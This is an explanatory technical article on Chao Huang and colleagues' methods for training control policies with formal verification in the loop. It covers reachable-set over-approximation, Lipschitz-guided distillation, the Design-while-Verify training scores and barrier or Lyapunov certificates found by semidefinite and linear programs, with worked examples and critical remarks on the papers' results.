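# Chao Huang's work on training controllers with formal verification in the loop

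## Why put a verifier inside the training of a controller?

Chao Huang is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property. He studied at Nanjing University, was a postdoctoral fellow with Qi Zhu at Northwestern University and a lecturer at Liverpool, and has been at Southampton since February 2024, according to the University of Southampton's page *Dr Chao Huang*. The papers discussed here are joint work, mostly with Zhu's group, and Yixuan Wang is first author of the three central ones.

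A controller is a function that reads a system's state and sets its control input. Engineers usually train a controller first and formally check it afterwards, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) call design-then-verify in *Design-while-Verify*. If the check fails, the engineers change something and train again. With neural networks, the effect of such a change is hard to predict, so the process may take many rounds and still end without a guarantee. Wang, Huang and colleagues propose running the verifier, a program that tries to prove the required property, during training and using its output to decide how to change the controller. Design-then-verify is still in use, for example in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026).

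### A car that has to keep its distance

One of the test cases in *Design-while-Verify* is a car following another vehicle. Two numbers make up its state, the gap s to the vehicle in front and the car's own speed v. The vehicle in front drives at a constant speed of 40. A state equation describes how the state changes from moment to moment:

ds/dt = 40 − v,  dv/dt = −0.2v + u

The gap shrinks whenever the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. The term −0.2v acts like drag, and u is the control input, which accelerates or brakes the car. A controller computes u from s and v. The simplest kind is linear, u = θ₁s + θ₂v, and training adjusts its two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. A small neural network can also serve as the controller, with a few hundred parameters. Both kinds use sampled control, which means the controller reads the state every 0.1 time units and holds u fixed until the next reading,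 while the car keeps moving. The car and controller form a closed-loop system because each affects the other.

The car starts with a gap between 122 and 124 and a speed between 48 and 52. Any gap of 120 or less is unsafe, and the goal is to reach a gap between 145 and 155 at a speed between 39.5 and 40.5. That leaves little room for error. If u stays at zero, a car that starts at a gap of 122 and a speed of 52 becomes unsafe after about 0.18 time units, less than two sampling periods.

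The authors want to prove a reach-avoid property, meaning that the system enters the goal set within a time limit and stays out of the unsafe set for that entire time. The property has to hold from every allowed starting state, and there are infinitely many of these, so no number of simulated runs can prove it.

Verifiers therefore work with whole sets of states. The reachable set consists of every state the closed-loop system can reach within the time limit from any allowed starting state. For the car with a linear controller, this set is easy to follow from one sampling instant to the next. The starting states fill a rectangle, and each sampling period turns one polygon into another by a matrix multiplication. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine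 in every case whether a system can reach a given state. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set but may be larger.

The verdict depends on where this larger set lies. If it stays clear of the unsafe set and at some moment fits entirely inside the goal set, the true reachable set does too, and the property is proved. If at some moment it lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every run of the car is unsafe at that moment, and the property is violated. If it lies only partly inside the unsafe set or the goal set, the verdict is "unknown", because the overlapping part may contain states the car can reach or only states it can't.

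A verifier of this sort is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts has the property. It is also incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a property that holds. Both terms also apply to training methods, where "incomplete" means that the method may fail to find a good controller even when one exists.

### How ReachNN encloses a neural network

A neural network is too irregular a function to push a set of states through directly. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replace it by a polynomial plus a bound on the error. Over the current set of states they use a Bernstein polynomial, which blends the network's values at evenly spaced points. For a single input x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree k is

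P(x) = Σᵢ κ(i/k) · C(k,i) · xⁱ(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where κ is the network, i runs from 0 to k, and C(k,i) is the binomial coefficient. The formula needs only the network's outputs, so it works whatever activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) the network has.

The error bound does need one fact about the network, its Lipschitz constant L. This is a number such that the outputs at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. It limits how fast the output can change with the input: if L is 10, a change of 1 in the gap changes the car's control input by at most 10. To bound the error over a box of states, ReachNN cuts side j of the box, of width wⱼ, into pⱼ pieces and compares polynomial and network at one sample point cₖ in each of the resulting cells. The bound is

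ε = L · √( Σⱼ (wⱼ/pⱼ)² ) + maxₖ ‖P(cₖ) − κ(cₖ)‖

The last term is the largest gap found at any sample point. The term with L accounts for the points in between, where neither function can have changed much from its value at the nearest sample. If L grows tenfold, keeping this term the same size requires dividing each side of the box into ten times as many pieces. That means a hundred times as many samples for a system with two state variables and a thousand times as many for one with three.

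Once the verifier has the polynomial and its bound, it moves forward one sampling period at a time. It encloses all control inputs the network could produce on the current set of states. It then passes the state equation to Flow*, an existing program for differential equations, which encloses every state the system can visit during the period. The enclosure at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next one.

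Errors accumulate for this reason. The verifier treats padding added in one period as real starting states in the next, and a larger set has wider sides, which raises the error bound again. The shape of the set adds padding too. A box drawn around a tilted region contains corners that no trajectory visits, and the next step carries those corners along (the "wrapping effect"). Methods that keep only the range of the network's output lose still more precision. Suppose the car brakes hard when the gap is small and gently when it is large. A verifier that uses only the range of u must allow for a car with a small gap that brakes gently, though the controller never produces that combination. A polynomial in the state keeps much of this link between state and input, which is the main argument for using one.

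So a controller can be safe and still come back as "unknown". *POLAR-Express*, which introduces a later verifier by a team that again includes Huang, gives an example. On a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables, the new tool proved the property in under 3 seconds. For the same network and task, Verisig 2.0, from another group, took 1,980 seconds, and a combination of Flow* with α,β-CROWN, a strong tool for bounding network outputs, returned "unknown" after 1,806 seconds. The paper also concedes that sampling, as in ReachNN, cannot handle more than a few dimensions, and newer tools work through the network layer by layer instead.

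### Retraining a network to make it easier to verify

When a verifier returns "unknown", one can either use a tighter verifier or change the network. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, which they believed to be the first work to use knowledge about verification to guide the training of neural-network controllers.

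They started with an experiment on a nonlinear system with two state variables. They trained networks with different Lipschitz constants to imitate the same optimal controller, then asked whether the system reaches a target region from every state in a small starting box. They used a separate set of networks for each of the three verifiers because some verifiers accept only certain activation functions.

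| Verifier | Lipschitz constant | Verdict | Control steps covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.34 | proved | 30 | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | unknown | 30 | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | 390 | unknown | 5 | 13 hours |
| Verisig | 11.3 | unknown | 22 | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | 100 | unknown | 14 | 11.2 s |
| Verisig | 400 | unknown | 5 | 3.0 s |
| Sherlock | 8.3 | proved | 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | 50 | proved | 30 | 6.0 s |
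| Sherlock | 93.6 | proved | 30 | 6.0 s |

ReachNN's results are what its error bound predicts. Verisig makes no explicit use of the Lipschitz constant (it rewrites each neuron as a differential equation), but it also failed earlier as the constant rose. Sherlock, the verifier Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan present in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (2019), was hardly affected. It also fits a polynomial to the network, but finds the error by solving an optimization problem rather than by sampling. The authors read this as a sign that the blow-up comes mainly from the way a tool builds its over-approximation, and much less from the controllers' behaviour. That seems right, though the networks tested with Sherlock had constants of at most 93.6, far below 390. This reading also means that a low Lipschitz constant helps particular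 verifiers but is not a general measure of how provable a controller is.

The constant is useful in practice because training can control it. An upper bound on it can be computed layer by layer from the sizes of the network's weight matrices, without calling a verifier. Fan and colleagues use this in a form of knowledge distillation, a technique in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Here the teacher is the controller that was hard to verify. The student has the same architecture and learns from the teacher's outputs on sampled states, so the method works even without the original training data.

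The student has two goals. One is a small regression error, the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The other is a small squared difference between its Lipschitz constant and a target value. Adding the two with fixed weights would be the usual approach, but the authors found such weights hard to choose. They compute a gradient for each goal separately, that is, the direction in which changing the network's parameters affects that goal fastest, and combine the two by a rule:

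- If the gradients broadly agree (their dot product is positive), the update follows the line that bisects the angle between them, and both goals improve.
- If they conflict, the update takes the gradient for the regression error and removes the part of it that would raise the Lipschitz constant.
- If they conflict but the regression error is already below a set tolerance, the roles change over. The update lowers the Lipschitz constant and leaves out the part that would spoil the imitation.

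Without the last rule, training would keep improving the imitation instead of lowering the constant. The tolerance varies randomly around its set value, which helps the search escape dead ends. In practice, one of the two quantities often rises as the other falls, but the constant decreases overall.

A fuller test involved steering a simulated car through a corridor with walls and a square obstacle. The car moves at constant speed, and the controller sets only its rate of turn. The original network, trained on 1.3 million examples from an optimal controller, had a Lipschitz constant of 244.3. It drove well in simulation, but ReachNN ran for 13 hours and returned "unknown" because the over-approximation touched the forbidden region at step 15 of 40. A student with a constant of 100 got as far as step 34 before its over-approximation touched a wall, after 13,765 seconds. For a student with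 a constant of 13.1, ReachNN proved the whole reach-avoid property in 4,657 seconds. Verisig, tested on a separate set of networks, could not prove the property for any of them, though lowering the constant from 348.6 to 17.1 moved the point of failure from step 6 to step 18.

The smoothest controller turns the car more slowly and so passes closer to the obstacle, a detail that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Retraining gave up some actual clearance from the obstacle in return for tighter bounds in the proof. The trade was worthwhile here because a proof exists for the student, which is the network that would drive the car, and none exists for the teacher. It might not have been worthwhile in a narrower corridor.

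Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) then built distillation into ReachNN*, a faster version of the verifier, as an option for users who get "unknown". In their worked example, verification of the original network ended in "unknown" after 12,718 seconds, and the retrained network passed in 103, not counting retraining, which took 245 seconds on average. For two controllers in the paper's benchmarks, the verdict was "violated", and the team did not try distillation on them. It would have been pointless, because a student that faithfully copies a failing controller will also fail, and neither of the student's two training goals involves the unsafe set or the target. The verifier runs only before and after retraining, and its verdict on the property never enters a gradient. *Design-while-Verify* instead calls the verifier at every training step and measures how far the reachable set lies from the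 unsafe set and from the goal.

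## How does "Design-while-Verify" turn reachable sets into a training signal?

Training needs a score that improves slightly whenever the controller does. Wang and colleagues compute this score from the reachable set, which the verifier calculates to reach its verdict. The verdict itself is too coarse, because the verifier can return "unknown" both for a controller that narrowly misses the goal and for one that heads the wrong way. To train the controller, they change its parameters slightly, measure how the score changes, and update the parameters in the direction that improves it.

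### Scoring by distance

Write R for the computed reachable set over the whole time limit, U for the unsafe set and G for the goal set. Vertical bars stand for the size of a set, which is a length for one state variable and an area for two. The safety score and the goal score are

d_u = −|R ∩ U| if R and U overlap, otherwise the shortest distance between them

d_g = |R ∩ G| if R and G overlap, otherwise minus the shortest distance between them

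A positive d_u proves safety from every starting state, but a positive d_g means only that R intersects the goal. Training maximizes d_u + d_g under the constraint that neither is negative.

The next step would normally be to differentiate the scores with respect to the controller's parameters, but the verifiers used here provide no derivatives. The authors estimate them instead. For a parameter θ and a small perturbation p, they run the verifier on the controller with θ + p and again with θ − p, and take the difference:

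∇d ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

They do this for both scores and then update the parameter:

θ ← θ + α∇d_u + β∇d_g

Here α and β are positive step lengths. Both signs are plus because both scores should rise. The printed algorithm has a minus before the safety term, which would steer the system toward the unsafe set. The loop ends when R meets the conditions or the update limit is reached.

### A system with one state and one parameter

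In a simple example, a system follows x[t+1] = (1 + θ)x[t] for three steps, with x starting between 1 and 1.2. The goal is the interval from 0 to 0.1, and any x of 1.5 or more is unsafe. In this example, θ is −0.55 and the perturbation is 0.05.

With θ at −0.5, every step halves the state. The interval of possible states shrinks from [1, 1.2] to [0.5, 0.6], then [0.25, 0.3], then [0.125, 0.15]. The lowest point of the last interval is 0.025 above the goal, so the goal score is −0.025. With θ at −0.6, the last interval is [0.064, 0.0768], which lies inside the goal, so the score is the interval's length, 0.0128. The gradient estimate is (−0.025 − 0.0128)/0.1, or about −0.38, so lowering θ raises the goal score. The system is closest to 1.5 at the start, so the safety score is 0.3 for both values of θ and doesn't affect the update. A step length of 0.1 would move θ to about −0.588, where the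 last interval is roughly [0.070, 0.084] and every starting state reaches the goal.

The algorithm would never take that step, though, because training stops at −0.55. The last interval there is about [0.091, 0.109], which already overlaps the goal, so both scores are positive. But a system that starts at 1.2 ends at 0.109, outside the goal.

To close this gap, Design-while-Verify adds a search over the starting set. It cuts the set into pieces, runs the verifier on each, and keeps those whose reachable set lies entirely inside the goal at some moment. It then cuts the remaining pieces more finely and tries again. In the example, with the starting interval cut into quarters, the piece [1, 1.05] passes and [1.05, 1.1] just fails, because its upper end reaches 0.1002. Finer cuts extend the proved part toward 1.097, the largest starting value from which the system reaches 0.1. The method returns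 the controller with this proved part of the starting set.

Once the reachable set overlaps the goal, the goal score measures the size of the overlap, so a good controller with a small reachable set can score low. In the example, at θ = −0.9 the system ends below 0.0013 from every start, far inside the goal, but scores only 0.0022, compared with 0.0128 at θ = −0.6. A looser verifier can also raise the score by padding the reachable set. Neither effect weakens the final proof, which requires the reachable set to lie inside the goal, but both can mislead training.

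### Scoring with the Wasserstein distance

The authors' alternative score treats sets as probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions z and v is

W(z, v) = inf_γ ∫ d(x, y) dγ(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between two points and γ ranges over all joint distributions whose marginals are z and v. If z and v are two piles of sand, each γ is a plan for moving the first pile into the shape of the second, and W is the average distance the sand travels under the cheapest plan.

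Wang and colleagues spread probability evenly over the last step of the reachable set, over the goal and over the unsafe set, which gives three distributions r, g and u. Training minimizes

J(r) = W(r, g) − W(r, u)

so the update subtracts the gradient of the distance to the goal and adds that of the distance to the unsafe set. (Here the printed algorithm has both signs reversed.) In the example, W(r, g) falls from 0.0875 at θ = −0.5 to about 0.027 at −0.6, so this score also favours a lower θ.

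A set near the middle of the goal gets a better J than one of the same size and shape at its edge, while the overlap score is the same for both. But J depends only on the last step, so it can still be good if the system passes through the unsafe set halfway and ends up far from it. The separate check on the whole reachable set detects this violation but doesn't show how to adjust the controller to fix it. The even spread also requires a bounded set, so a region like x ≥ 1.5 has to be cut off at some finite value.

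The paper's main argument for this score is convexity, since a convex function has no local minimum worse than its global one. The authors derive a bound for a controller θ̂ at which J has almost stopped improving:

J(r_θ̂) − J(r\*) ≤ ε + ‖δJ/δr_θ̂‖ · inf_v ‖r_θ̂ − r\* − φᵀv‖

In this formula, r\* is the best distribution any controller can produce, ε measures how far θ̂ is from a true stationary point, and δJ/δr is the sensitivity of the objective to the distribution. The matrix φ describes how the distribution changes with the parameters, and v ranges over parameter changes up to a fixed size. The last factor is small if, to first order, one of these changes would turn the current distribution into the best one.

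It need not be small, and computing it requires knowing r\*. The bound is a reason to try this score, but it does not guarantee that training arrives at a point like θ̂, or that a controller with a near-optimal J has the reach-avoid property. The derivation also assumes that J is convex in r. W(r, g) is convex, but J subtracts a second convex function from it, so J may not be convex.

### What the method guarantees

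The soundness theorem guarantees that, from every starting state in the proved part, the system with the learned controller reaches the goal set without entering the unsafe set. This is true almost by definition, because the method accepts only what a sound verifier has established. A bad score or gradient can waste hours of computing but can't produce a false proof. The theorem assumes that training succeeded rather than stopping at the iteration limit, because the search over starting states checks only whether the system reaches the goal.

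The method is incomplete for two reasons. The approximate gradient may never lead to a good controller when one exists. And even if training finds one, the verifier may be too loose to prove anything about it.

### Three test systems

The first test system is the car from the previous section, with a linear controller. The second is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables:

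dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u

It starts in a square of side 0.02 around (−0.5, 0.5) and has to reach a square of side 0.1 around the origin. The unsafe box, with x₁ between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.35, lies roughly on the way. The third system has three state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁³ − x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₃,  dx₃/dt = u

The system starts in a cube of side 0.02 around (0.39, 0.46, 0.26). The goal is to bring x₁ between −0.5 and −0.28 and x₂ between 0 and 0.28. The unsafe region has x₁ between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.55 and 0.6. Neural networks control the second and third systems.

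*Design-while-Verify* uses Flow* to compute the reachable sets for the car, and both ReachNN and POLAR for the networks. Huang, Fan and colleagues built POLAR to avoid ReachNN's sampling over the whole state space (*POLAR*, 2021). POLAR works through the network one layer at a time, carrying a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. Each neuron's activation function has a single input, so a one-variable polynomial can approximate it. POLAR tries both a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever leaves the smaller error. It also stores error intervals together with the matrices that transform them, which avoids drawing a new box around the error at every layer. On a benchmark with four state variables, POLAR took 30 seconds, while ReachNN*, the faster version of ReachNN, took 13,350 seconds.

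Two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods serve as baselines. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from simulated experience without using the system's equations. SVG (stochastic value gradient) uses a model of the system to differentiate the expected reward along simulated runs. For both, the reward is higher for states near the centre of the goal and far from the centre of the unsafe set. The percentages below come from 500 simulated runs with random starting states.

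| System | Method | Iterations | Safe | Reached goal | Verdict | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | SVG | 401 | 91% | 91% | unsafe | not given |
| Car | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | unknown | not given |
| Car | Wasserstein, Flow* | 64 | 100% | 100% | proved | 6.05 s |
| Car | geometric, Flow* | 62 | 100% | 100% | proved | 6.05 s |
| Oscillator | SVG | 388 | 98.2% | 98.2% | unsafe | not given |
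| Oscillator | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | unknown | not given |
| Oscillator | Wasserstein, ReachNN | 9 | 100% | 100% | proved | 516 s |
| Oscillator | geometric, ReachNN | 11 | 100% | 100% | proved | 516 s |
| Oscillator | Wasserstein, POLAR | 9 | 100% | 100% | proved | 72 s |
| Oscillator | geometric, POLAR | 12 | 100% | 100% | proved | 72 s |
| 3D system | SVG | 295 | 100% | 100% | proved | not given |
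| 3D system | DDPG | 9,000 | 96% | 3.6% | unsafe | not given |
| 3D system | Wasserstein, ReachNN | 6 | 100% | 100% | proved | 195 s |
| 3D system | geometric, ReachNN | 7 | 100% | 100% | proved | 195 s |
| 3D system | Wasserstein, POLAR | 42 | 100% | 100% | proved | 23 s |
| 3D system | geometric, POLAR | 18 | 100% | 100% | proved | 23 s |

The most important result is that the verification-guided controllers passed every time. The claim of faster convergence is much weaker. Training took nine iterations, compared with 13,700 for DDPG, but each of the nine includes several runs of a verifier, and together they take about 77 minutes with ReachNN or 11 with POLAR. DDPG would be slower than the ReachNN version only if each DDPG iteration took more than a third of a second. The paper gives no running times for the baselines, so it's unclear which method is faster.

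The baselines also had a harder task than the label "design-then-verify" suggests, because their rewards don't express the reach-avoid property and the experiment doesn't include the retraining an engineer would do after a failed check. Even so, SVG passed verification on the 3D system. On the oscillator, about a fifth of DDPG's simulated runs never reached the goal, so even a perfect verifier would not have passed that controller, although "Design-while-Verify" attributes its "unknown" result to over-approximation.

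For the oscillator with the geometric score, the proof covers only starting values of x₁ from −0.502 to −0.49, which is 60% of an already tiny range. With the Wasserstein score, it covers the whole range, perhaps because that score pulls the reachable set toward the middle of the goal.

The problems are also small in other ways. None has more than three state variables, and both systems with neural networks start from sets only 0.02 wide in each direction. Wider starting sets take more computing time. When Huang and colleagues widened the starting set of a quadrotor benchmark eightfold, POLAR's running time rose from 270 to 1,271 seconds, and the error interval they tracked grew about 600-fold. The Design-while-Verify experiments show that the loop can work, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work for a controller of realistic size.

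### When the over-approximation drowns the signal

The difference method estimates the gradient from how the score changes when θ changes slightly. When padding makes up most of the reachable set, the score mainly reflects the padding, so the estimated gradient is a poor guide to improving the controller.

A tighter verifier would give a cleaner signal, but each iteration would take longer. Wang and colleagues compare two settings of ReachNN on the oscillator with the Wasserstein score. The tighter setting needed about 7 iterations of 780 seconds each, and the looser one about 9 iterations of 516 seconds, so the looser setting was slightly faster overall, at 77 minutes against 91. The difference of two iterations is no larger than the spread they report between runs, and a single comparison on an easy system can't show which tradeoff between tightness and speed is best on a hard one. POLAR's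 results on the 3D system with the Wasserstein score show a similar tradeoff, as its iterations were eight times faster than ReachNN's, but it needed seven times as many.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) found another limit when they independently tested the difference method in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. It worked on the oscillator and the cruise-control car but did poorly on a unicycle, a vehicle with three state variables and two control inputs that had to pass two obstacles on the way to its goal. Their own method computes reachable sets with CROWN, which encloses each operation in the network between linear bounds. These bounds are differentiable, so one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the computed set, however many parameters there are. Perturbing each of the 1,170 parameters in their unicycle network separately would take 2,340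 verifier runs per update. On the oscillator, training took 44.52 seconds with their method and 187.60 with the difference method. The loss functions differed slightly, so the unicycle result doesn't isolate the gradient as the cause, but the choice of loss doesn't change how many verifier runs separate perturbation needs.

Padding remains a problem even with exact gradients. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) describes training that penalizes the growth of differentiable reachable sets, and reports that it can become unstable over long horizons and with large uncertainty about the starting state. The sets can be excessively large early in training, so the paper uses a curriculum to stabilize this phase. In *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan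 and colleagues (2022) get exact gradients without computing reachable sets. They differentiate through the search for a certificate, a function whose existence proves a property of the closed-loop system.

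## How can a failed search for a proof guide reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each state and control input, and training adjusts the controller to raise the expected total score over a run, with later scores counting for less. Model-based reinforcement learning also uses equations that describe the system, and may have to estimate their parameters from the runs. A high reward does not prove that a controller is safe, so in their joint method (ICCPS 2023), Wang and colleagues search for a certificate after every update. If the search fails, they measure how far it fell short and change the controller in the direction that reduces this shortfall.

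### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B is a certificate of safety. If X is the region in which the system operates, X₀ the set of starting states and U the unsafe set, B has to satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 in X₀,  B(x) > 0 in U,  dB/dt ≤ λB(x) in X

dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the closed-loop system moves, and λ is a constant chosen in advance. The conditions come from *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013). The third condition implies that B(x(t)) ≤ B(x(0))·e^(λt) along every run. Since B starts at or below zero, it stays there, and the system never enters the unsafe set, where B is positive. Unlike the proofs in *Design-while-Verify*, this proof covers unlimited time and doesn't need a reachable set.

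If λ is zero, the barrier function B cannot rise during a run. A negative λ lets B rise towards zero without crossing it, which makes barriers easier to find. On a system with two state variables, Kong and colleagues searched for polynomial barriers of every degree from 2 to 10. With λ = 0 they found one only at degree 4, but with each of three negative values they found one at every degree.

A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. Wang and colleagues require only that V ≥ 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0 in X. The usual conditions, given in *The Lyapunov and Lasalle Theorems* from the University of Michigan, also require V to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Even these prove only that a system starting close to the target stays close to it. Proving that the system converges to the target requires dV/dt to be strictly negative away from it, as MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*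 explains. The ICCPS paper's definition of stability includes convergence, so the paper's conditions do not establish stability in that sense.

The conditions also apply only inside X, and a run might leave X. A theorem in Stanford University lecture notes deals with this by requiring a set of the form V ≤ α that lies inside X. A system that starts in such a set can't leave it, because V would have to rise, which the conditions rule out.

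### A problem on two levels

The lower-level problem treats the controller as given and looks for the coefficients β of a certificate. Its result is c\*, the smallest slack, which measures how far the certificate conditions must be loosened before some β can meet them. The upper-level problem chooses the controller parameters θ and estimates the system's unknown parameters α:

maximize reward(θ, α) − ρ·c\*(θ, α)² − ‖α − α₀‖²

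The first term is the expected discounted reward, ρ weights the penalty on slack, and α₀ holds the true parameter values. (The paper uses λ for both ρ and the barrier constant.) Because α₀ is unknown during training, the algorithm can't compute the last term. Instead, it updates α from the change in the state between successive time steps.

The method fixes θ before searching for a certificate, because the derivative dV/dt contains products of θ and β and a search for both at once would not be convex. With θ fixed, the conditions are linear in β, so a solver can find the smallest slack without getting stuck in a local minimum.

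### Turning the conditions into a semidefinite program

Each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative over a region. Deciding this exactly is hard, but a sum of squares can never be negative, and sums of squares are easier to find. For example,

x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1²

A solver finds such forms by writing the polynomial as wᵀQw, where w lists monomials, here 1 and x, and Q is a symmetric matrix. Matching coefficients gives the linear equations Q₁₁ = 2, 2Q₁₂ = −2 and Q₂₂ = 1. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some matching Q has no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which good solvers exist.

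Most conditions have to hold only in part of the state space. If that part is the set where g(x) ≥ 0, the solver looks for a second sum of squares, σ, such that p − σg is also a sum of squares. Since σg is nonnegative in that region, p is too, though it may be negative elsewhere.

Each coefficient of the polynomial may differ from the corresponding sum of entries in Q by up to a slack c, which the solver minimizes. If c reaches zero, the match is exact and the certificate exists.

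As printed, the sum-of-squares conditions for a barrier are too weak. They require only B ≥ 0 in the unsafe set, so B = 0 everywhere satisfies all of them, whatever the controller does. Kong and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a small positive constant from B in the unsafe-set condition. Similarly, V = 0 satisfies the printed Lyapunov conditions. *Linear Relaxations of Polynomial Positivity for Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis* (Ben Sassi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to build a small, fixed positive term into V. The experiments must have used some safeguard of this kind, because otherwise the slack would have started at zero and training would have stopped immediately.

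### How the slack changes the controller

Consider a system with one state, dx/dt = x + u, and the controller u = θx, so that dx/dt = (1 + θ)x. Without control, the state grows exponentially. Let V = x² be the only candidate certificate, and let the conditions apply to all real x. Then dV/dt = 2(1 + θ)x², and −dV/dt has to be a sum of squares. Its one coefficient, −2(1 + θ), must lie within c of a nonnegative number, so the smallest slack is

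c\* = max(0, 2(1 + θ))

The joint method updates the controller by

θ ← θ + l(∇reward − 2ρc\*∇c\*)

where l is the step length and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Take ρ = 1, l = 0.05 and no reward term. At θ = 0 the slack is 2 and its gradient is also 2, so θ moves to −0.05 · 2 · 2 · 2 = −0.4. The next step takes it to −0.64. The slack falls from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.72. Each step removes 40% of what is left, because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks along with the slack.

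This makes it easy for a reward to hold the slack above zero. Suppose the reward favours weak control and its gradient is always 2. Training comes to rest where this pull balances the penalty, at 2 = 4ρc\*. With ρ = 1, that happens at θ = −0.75, where the slack is 0.5 and the state still grows. A weight of 10 moves the balance point to a slack of 0.05 and a weight of 100 to 0.005, but no finite weight moves it to zero. (A penalty on c\* itself would not fade in this way, and here any weight above 1 would be enough.)

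The algorithm therefore raises the weight ρ after every update. Wang and colleagues prove that for a fixed weight and suitable step lengths, training reaches a stationary point, but they acknowledge that the slack there need not be zero, as at θ = −0.75 in the example. Their stronger theorem assumes that training finds the exact global maximum for each weight and that the weights grow without bound. Under these assumptions, every limit of the resulting controllers has a certificate, and no other controller with a certificate earns a higher reward. In the example, the exact maxima lie at θ = −1 + 1/(4ρ), which approaches −1 as ρ grows.

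The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as used in practice, which takes one gradient step per weight on a problem that may have many local maxima. The algorithm can also succeed in ways the theorem doesn't describe. From θ = −0.75, one step with ρ = 10 and the same step length overshoots to −1.65, where the slack is zero and training ends with a valid certificate.

The limit θ = −1 also shows why strict conditions matter. At this value, dx/dt = 0, so V never rises and the printed conditions hold, but the state stays where it starts instead of approaching the target. Replacing the condition on V with dV/dt ≤ −0.1x² would require θ ≤ −1.05.

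### Differentiating through a solver

For larger systems, c\* has no formula, so a solver has to compute it. The joint method gets the gradient with a technique from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019), which splits the computation into three steps. The first translates θ into the data of a cone program, a standard form that includes semidefinite and linear programs. The second solves that program, and the third picks the wanted variables out of the solution. The first and third steps are affine maps. The second is differentiable through its optimality conditions, which are equations that any solution must satisfy. If θ changes slightly, the solution has to change so that these equations still hold, and a linear system gives the size of that change.

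A single backward pass computes the gradient for all controller parameters, as in the method of Chaudhury and colleagues. But the technique assumes a unique solution. A cone program may have several solutions or none (*Differentiating Through a Cone Program*, 2019), and several certificates can share the same smallest slack. Where the derivative doesn't exist, the software of Agrawal and colleagues substitutes a least-squares estimate, so the gradient is not always exact. More recent work on such derivatives includes *dOPT* (2026), which covers convex conic programs whose objective and constraints all depend on the parameters.

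Other researchers had already trained controllers and certificates together, but without a proof inside the loop. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) train a neural controller alongside a neural barrier function and a neural Lyapunov-like function, using a loss that measures violations of the certificate conditions. Minimizing this loss doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold, so they verify the networks after training. The semidefinite program checks the conditions over the whole region at every update, but only for polynomials.

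### Linear programs as a cheaper alternative

The joint method can also use a linear program, which replaces squares with products of the polynomials that define the region. The polynomials 1 − x and 1 + x are nonnegative when x is between −1 and 1, so their products, such as (1 − x)²(1 + x), are too. A sum of these products with nonnegative weights, known as a Handelman representation, is also nonnegative. Matching coefficients gives only linear constraints on the weights, with no condition on eigenvalues.

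Some polynomials have a Handelman representation or the sum-of-squares form that the semidefinite version needs, but not both. Ben Sassi and colleagues show that x² has no Handelman representation between −1 and 1. At x = 0 every product of constraints is positive but x² is zero, so all the weights would have to be zero. On the unit square, xy is itself a product of constraints, but it lacks the sum-of-squares form. The slack formula in the one-state example therefore applies only to the semidefinite version.

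The same obstacle affects stability proofs more widely. dV/dt is always zero at an equilibrium, and the target equilibrium usually lies inside the region, where all the products are positive, so plain Handelman products can't represent −dV/dt unless it is zero everywhere. The paper still reports Lyapunov functions from linear programs, so these must depend on something more, perhaps a numerical tolerance or a division of the region into pieces.

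Rounding also matters for semidefinite programs, because their solvers are numerical and a slack that looks like zero may not be zero. Kong and colleagues recheck whether each solution actually gives sums of squares. For linear programs, solvers can avoid rounding by using exact arithmetic.

Both versions are incomplete. A nonnegative polynomial may have neither form at the chosen degree, and Ben Sassi and colleagues cite a polynomial system that is globally stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. In such cases the slack stays positive even for a good controller, and its gradient can push training away from that controller.

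### Safety while training is still going on

A certificate covers only the final controller. To protect the earlier training runs, Wang and colleagues compute a shielding set in advance. It contains every state from which the system could be unsafe at the next time step, for any parameter values within the known bounds. If a run enters this set, the algorithm stops it and starts a new one. Restarting is easy in a simulator, but it isn't an option for a real car that is one time step away from a collision.

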